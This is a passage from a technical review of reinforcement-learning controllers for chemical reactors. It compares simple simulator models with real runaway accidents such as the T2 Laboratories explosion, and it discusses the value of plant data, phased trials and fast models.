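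The treatment of operators is weaker. The plant's new procedure gives them two minutes after the alarm to isolate C-1 and one minute to isolate C-2, but Mukharror and colleagues cite an industry guideline under which ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable. They argue that control-room staff can press a switch quickly, though people in the field could not act in time. They report no trial with operators. The relief valves are large enough for the worst simulated case, which is much better evidence of safety than the one-minute rule.

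### T2 Laboratories

Comparison with a real runaway reaction is a harder test of a simulation's realism. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes how a batch reactor exploded on 19 December 2007 at T2 Laboratories, a small manufacturer of a petrol additive in Jacksonville, Florida. Operators heated the reactor to melt sodium metal and start the first reaction, which then warmed the mixture by itself. Cooling should have begun at about 182 °C, but the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 pm the process operator had a colleague call the owners about a cooling problem, and at 1:33 the vessel burst. The explosion, equivalent to about 635 kg of TNT, killed four people and injured 32.

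The example CSTR can represent the loss of cooling, which the Board considers the only credible trigger. It has no place for most of what turned that loss into an explosion:

| What the Board found at T2 | What the example reactor has |
|---|---|
| Above 199 °C, sodium reacted with the solvent and released much more energy | One reaction |
| The main reaction produced hydrogen, and the runaway drove up the pressure | No gas and no pressure |
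| The relief disc opened at about 28 bar, too late to stop the second reaction | No relief system |
| A single valve, air-supply, pipe or thermometer fault could stop the cooling | Coolant at exactly the temperature the policy sets |
| Mineral scale could build up in the cooling jacket | Constant heat transfer |
| Operators had no emergency instructions for lost cooling and no backup water at hand | No operators |
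| The company had increased the batch size by a third without a recorded analysis | Constant volume and feed |

A more elaborate simulator would not necessarily have helped with the second reaction. The co-owner who developed the process ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor and reported that the temperature never exceeded 193 °C. A model fitted to those tests would have covered temperatures only up to about 6 °C below the start of the reaction that destroyed the plant, and an RL policy trained on it would have treated 200 °C much like 190 °C. In the Board's tests, the second reaction heated the mixture by 1,300 °C per minute, about 12 times the heating rate of the example reactor when full of fresh feed.

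The small reactor was also misleading about cooling, because it occasionally needed heating but never cooling. The production reactor held about 9,300 litres and, if its shape was the same, had about one twenty-first of the small reactor's wall area per litre. The difference emerged in production, when three of T2's first ten batches heated up unexpectedly. T2 changed the recipe and added cooling instead of stopping to investigate.

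A better controller would probably not have prevented the explosion. T2's control system already injected water according to how fast the temperature rose, and the Board found no evidence that it malfunctioned or that the operator made a mistake. In STPA terms, the most likely scenario is a correct command that never took effect. A relief disc set at about 5 bar could have prevented the explosion, because at that pressure the liquid would have boiled off during the first reaction and carried heat and reactants out of the vessel. A model without pressure or boiling cannot test this safeguard.

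One of T2's design consultants had recommended a HAZOP, but the Board found no evidence that anyone did one. It believes that a thorough study would probably have led the company to test the reaction and the limits of its cooling and relief systems. The HAZOP's most valuable result would have been a request for these laboratory tests, because nobody could have written a sensible constraint for a controller without them.

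Once the chemistry is known, a small model can reproduce the accident. *T2 Laboratories Explosion*, by Willey, Cutlip and Fogler, turns it into a student exercise with two reactions, the pressure in the space above the liquid, and a heat-transfer term that students set to zero. The CSTR in the YANN study also has a dangerous second reaction. The student exercise assumes that the solvent starts to decompose at 490 K (217 °C), which is 18 °C above the temperature at which the Board saw the second reaction begin. A developer who copied that value into a reward penalty would set the limit too high.

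Unrecognised reactions still cause accidents. In November 2024 a reactor making caramel colouring exploded in Louisville, Kentucky, and killed two workers. Tests by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board showed that the ingredients could run away even within the reactor's normal range of temperature and pressure, according to Insurance Journal's *Runaway Reaction Likely Caused Fatal Explosion at Food Color Plant in Ky* (2025). A shield that only kept this reactor within that range would have allowed every action leading to a runaway. The relief system was not designed for such a reaction, the Board's chairman says in Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says* (2026). The Board's final report, *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), lists safe operating limits among its safety issues.

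### What plant data and a phased trial add

ENEOS Materials could compare its simulator with the real column, which none of the benchmark studies could do. According to Control Global, engineers built the dynamic model from plant data, then checked the trained policy's actions against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If they could not explain the policy's behaviour, they went back to training. Operators also spent months reviewing each suggestion, which gave them another chance to notice where the simulator and the column differed.

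The column also exposed the policy to variation that nobody had to design into a simulator. In the first year of operation, the policy handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and daily changes in the feedstock, which is good evidence about normal operation. The company still depended on simulation and its existing safeguards for lost cooling or a frozen level reading, because a well-run plant tries to avoid such failures during a trial. The article does not specify which failures the simulator included.

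### Why simple models are still useful

Simple models have advantages for this research. Anyone can rebuild the example reactor from two equations and a short list of constants, then check a published claim by hand. A detailed industrial model usually needs a commercial licence and confidential plant data. It can also produce errors that are hard to notice. For example, Janošovský and colleagues' simulator gave a hot reactor a temperature below the freezing point of its contents.

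Simulator speed matters even more. If a detailed simulator took one second per control step, a PC-Gym training run of 50,000 steps would take about 14 hours, which is tolerable. Bo and colleagues tested 20 policies for 10,000 episodes of 200 steps each, which would take 23 days per policy. Without a fast model, they could hardly have found how widely failure rates vary between policies trained in the same way.

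The two equations also reproduce the feature that matters most for runaway, which is that heating grows faster than cooling above a certain temperature. The findings that temperature penalties come too late and that a fixed coolant range is not enough depend almost entirely on this feature. They should therefore hold for many cooled reactors with a strongly exothermic reaction, although the temperatures will differ. The error in Marques and Alvarez's safety index depends even less on the simulation, because it comes from the formula and would remain in any plant where heating thins the product.

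Numerical limits do not transfer to reactors of other sizes. The point of no return between 356 and 357 K applies to one 100-litre reactor with instant cooling. If that reactor were scaled up a hundredfold, with the same shape, residence time and heat transfer per square metre, holding it at 350 K would take coolant at about 118 K (−155 °C). The larger plant would need a different cooling system, which would create a new set of unsafe control actions.

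Failure rates and guarantees depend just as much on the model used. Zero failures in 10,000 episodes is strong evidence about how a controller handles disturbances of up to 2 K in a simulated reactor. If the simulation doesn't include a blocked water pipe, though, even a million more episodes would provide no evidence about how the controller would handle one. A failure in a simple model is more informative than a success, because the controller failed even with accurate sensors and perfect valves. The failure still needs checking, since a crude model can also produce problems that the real plant doesn't have.

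Comparisons between controllers vary in how likely they are to apply to other plants. Brandner and Lucia's recipe policies beat direct RL by a wide margin because conventional loops kept control of the temperature. Since that cause is physical, the result has a fair chance of carrying over to similar batch reactors. The ranking of SAC and DDPG reversed even within one simulated CSTR, so there is little reason to expect it to hold on another plant.

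The three benchmark studies in the table do not show how severe an accident would be, because their models do not calculate releases, fires or injuries. A developer who wants penalty weights that reflect harm has to take them from a separate consequence analysis.

Engineers could use both a simple and a detailed model. Adding a coolant delay, a valve that can stick, a second reaction and a pressure balance to the example reactor would take only a few equations and leave it fast enough for training. Engineers could then search this model for the worst few hundred cases and rerun those in a detailed simulator with relief valves and interlocks. At an hour per case, 300 cases would take less than two weeks on one computer.
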